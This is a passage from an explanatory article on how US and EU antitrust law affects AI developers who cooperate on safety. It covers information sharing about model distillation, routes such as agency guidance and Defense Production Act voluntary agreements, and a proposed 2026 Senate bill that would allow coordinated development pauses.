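The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether cooperation on AI safety needs an exemption, and it quotes seven answers. Two experts wanted no exemption and didn't ask for guidance, four preferred guidance to an exemption, and one was open to either. One of the first two thought the developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, and called for regulation instead. One of those who wanted guidance pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated exemption.

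### What developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has organized several exchanges of safety and security information without an antitrust exemption. One subject is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that suspects a customer of copying its model this way could warn the others, for instance by sharing the customer's account details, network addresses or patterns of use.

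Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they hadn't discussed how to counter it. His testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), written by people who helped develop a legislative proposal on this problem through the Law Reform Institute.

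Antitrust law treats sharing data differently from limiting output. Developers can share data to identify copying, but countering it may require them to limit output. Suppose three American developers have equally capable models, and a foreign company needs access to only one of them to train a copy. If two developers restrict their models to trusted customers and the third doesn't, the foreign company can copy the third developer's model. All three would have to restrict access together to prevent this, but that could look like an agreement to keep products off the market.

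Antitrust fears probably aren't the only obstacle to cooperation. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit it. A company that doesn't want to cooperate can also use antitrust risk as an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

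### Lawful routes to a pact

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes offer different degrees of protection. The table compares five possible routes, including two that would need new legislation.

| Route | Covers monitoring data? | Covers pacing commitments? | Protects against private lawsuits? |
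|---|---|---|---|
| Binding statute | Yes, if it requires reports | Yes, if it requires limits | Largely, for conduct it requires |
| Agency guidance or business review letter | It could | It could | No |
| Joint-research statute | Some research and test data | No | Partly, by limiting damages |
| Government-sponsored voluntary agreement | It could | Possibly | Yes, for conduct under the agreement |
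| July 2026 Senate bill | Yes, except price and cost data | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department | Yes, if developers prove their purpose |

A binding statute gives the strongest protection against antitrust liability, but only for what it requires. If Congress ordered a 60-day wait before a developer could use a new model to build the next one, and the developers privately agreed on 90 days, they couldn't use the statute to defend the extra 30 days. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass such a law.

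**Agency guidance** would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to sue. Neither stops customers or states from suing, and Just Security notes that review letters often take months. That is too slow for a newly discovered danger but might suit a standing agreement that developers negotiate in advance.

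The joint-research statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit plaintiffs to actual damages. In the *Buist* example, that would reduce the possible award from $540 million to $180 million. Developers might use the statute to run joint safety tests and exchange the results. The statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it can't cover a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

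Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets officials sponsor **voluntary agreements** among competitors that help provide for the national defense, and it gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

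Those suppliers were trying to get more goods to hospitals, so using the law for an agreement to hold back a product would be unusual. Such an agreement would also need a willing sponsor, and the administration has criticized the companies' request for an exemption. The White House accord doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law, because it is a voluntary document signed with the president.

### The July 2026 Senate bill

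The U.S. Senate's proposed *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* is the legal route that best fits an agreement among AI developers. Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced the bill in July 2026. It lists six kinds of AI security risk, including help with making weapons, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. The bill would let developers share information and assistance to address these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

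A developer facing an antitrust suit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk. The bill allows other purposes to make up only an insubstantial part of the developer's reasons. Plaintiffs would probably quote Amodei's argument that coordination lets companies slow down without losing their commercial advantage.

The bill is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the FTC had said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't block such sharing, but companies remained uncertain until Congress acted 20 months later. At the doubling rate METR found, the tasks AI systems can complete would become 32 times as long in that time.

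The bill's protection for sharing information doesn't extend to exchanges of price or cost information, and computing records collected for monitoring can reveal costs. If a developer reports using 100 million chip-hours and its rivals know that a chip-hour costs about $2, they can infer that it spent about $200 million. A trustee that reported only whether each developer had complied would avoid most of this problem. The bill also doesn't say whether developers could fine a member that broke the pact.

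Its safeguards depend heavily on the developers' purpose. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department, but they wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for an answer. Once they had proved their purpose, the government could stop the pact only by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. A pact made in good faith could therefore remain in force even if it did nothing to reduce those risks and cost customers a great deal. The department would also have to keep the notices from the public, so subscribers might not learn that a pact existed unless the developers announced it.

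Just Security considers it highly unlikely that companies could abuse these protections, though the Law Reform Institute advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Requiring an expiry date and an independent check on whether the pause reduced the danger would make abuse even harder. Earlier in 2026, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted any exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued.

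### The position in Europe

EU law is in some ways stricter. The EU's treaty specifically prohibits agreements that restrict competition by limiting technical development, and the Commission treated the German carmakers' understanding about exhaust cleaning as a restriction by object. The Commission could treat a pause agreed among AI developers the same way, without having to show that the pause had delayed any model.

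European courts have sometimes been more open than American ones to goals other than competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for the proper practice of law. But in *European Superleague Company* (2023), the court held that this reasoning can't justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition.

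Developers could still try to defend a pause by pointing to its benefits, but consumers would have to get a fair share of them. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, some benefits to society as a whole can count if the people who benefit largely overlap with the product's customers, though mainly in the context of environmental and social goals. Developers might be able to show such an overlap because so many people use AI.

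Developers would find it harder to prove that the agreement was necessary if each could have made its own models safe without one. They would need evidence that competition prevented them from doing so. They would also have to keep competing in other ways, such as on price and on the models they had already released. An American exemption wouldn't protect them in Europe, because the Commission can fine companies for an agreement that restricts competition there, wherever they made it.
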